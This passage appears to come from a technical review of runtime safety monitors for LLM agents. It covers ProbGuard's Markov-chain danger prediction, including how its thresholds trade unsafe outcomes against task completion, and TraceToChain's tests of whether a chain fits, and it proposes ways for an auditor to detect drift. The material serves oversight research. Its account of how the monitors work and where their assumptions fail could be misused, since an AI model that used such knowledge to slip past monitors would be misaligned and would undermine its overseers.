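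ProbGuard's PAC guarantee for the calculated probability holds if there are enough recorded runs. Wang and Wei estimate that one property requires 185 to 1,016 runs for an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence. They used 30 per task or driving scenario, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments. The guarantee also assumes that the real process is a Markov chain over the chosen states, which drift could violate.

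They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
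| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe outcomes but cut the completion rate by more than four fifths. Adding a warning was a much better compromise, because it removed about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes and kept four fifths of the completed tasks.

Wang and Wei also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds in advance. The 38.66-second warning required a threshold of 0.7, at which the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

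Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard with their own failure predictor on five datasets. With the best of 20 settings, ProbGuard had an AUROC of 0.525 to 0.723, while their predictor had 0.703 to 0.941. The comparison puts ProbGuard at a disadvantage because these datasets have no predicates for it to use. Cho and colleagues instead gave it one state for each activity, and they did not give it the message lengths and error rates that their predictor used.

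ProbGuard predicts danger and does not measure drift, but an auditor could adapt it to do so by adding a predicate such as "the context has more than 50,000 tokens". The chain would then have separate transition probabilities for short and long contexts. If the robot returned to the stove less often in long contexts, these probabilities would show the difference, and the monitor's predictions would reflect it. The extra predicate at most doubles the number of states. The long-context states would need enough recorded visits, which would take many runs to collect if long episodes are rare.

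### Testing whether a Markov chain fits

The assumption that worries Wang and Wei can be tested. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a procedure that fits a DTMC to agent runs and then checks whether the chain is good enough to use. TraceToChain automatically groups similar steps into states and adds two final states, success and failure. The chain gives the probability that the agent will succeed within any number of steps, including more steps than the recorded runs had.

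Such an extrapolation is accurate only if the agent doesn't change. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.05 and fails with probability 0.02 at each step. Of the runs still going after 20 steps, the chain predicts that 0.05 / 0.07, or 71%, will eventually succeed. If the chance of failure rises to 0.05 per step in longer runs, only 50% of them will.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. One is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts. The other checks whether the next state depends only on the current state or also on the one before it. For this, the procedure fits a second-order chain, which uses the last two states, and compares the Akaike information criterion (AIC) of the two chains:

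difference in AIC = −2 · (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2 · (k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of free parameters. A negative difference means the longer memory improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters, so the procedure rejects the first-order chain.

The researchers needed the AIC comparison to detect chains of the wrong order. They generated 15 sets of runs from second-order chains and fitted first-order chains to them. The test of success times rejected none of the fitted chains, but the AIC comparison rejected all 15. A simple chain can thus predict when agents succeed and still misrepresent how they behave. The same could be true of the correct/incorrect chain of He and colleagues, who measured its errors in predicting accuracy but did not test its order.

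*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also treats constant probabilities over a run as an assumption to test, and recommends splitting the data if either check fails. But neither compares early steps directly with late ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses any change that does not affect the success times, and the AIC comparison detects such a change only indirectly.

An agent might alternate between editing files and running tests, switching with probability 0.9 in the first half of a run and 0.5 in the second. A first-order chain fitted to the whole run gives switching a probability of 0.7. A second-order chain does better by about 0.018 nats per step, because an agent that has just switched is more likely to be in the first half. At that rate, the AIC comparison takes about 114 steps on average to reject the first-order chain. Fitting separate first-order chains to the two halves uses as many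 parameters as the second-order chain but gains 0.102 nats per step, so it takes only about 20 steps. An auditor looking for drift should therefore add this comparison to the procedure.

The paper's main validation used artificial runs modeled on seven agent frameworks. For each framework, the researchers fitted a chain to 200 runs and compared its predictions with 200 other runs. The predicted and actual chances of success within a given number of steps, up to 50, never differed by more than 0.053. Since the runs came from Markov chains with some noise, this shows that the procedure can recover a chain when there is one. The paper states that this result does not prove that real agents behave like Markov chains.

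The entropy figures of Cho and colleagues allow a rough check of the first-order chain on real runs. Their SWE-agent data contain about 110,000 steps, and knowing the last two symbols instead of only the last one reduces uncertainty about the next by 0.26 bits, or 0.18 nats, per step. A second-order chain would therefore gain about 20,000 nats in log-likelihood. With 24 symbols, it has at most about 12,700 extra parameters, so the AIC comparison would reject the first-order chain. This is probably because all messages to the agent share a state, which hides the action before each message. If each message's symbol included the command it answers, an automaton with one state per symbol could represent that action, and a drift test could compare how the agent follows up its edits early and late in a run.
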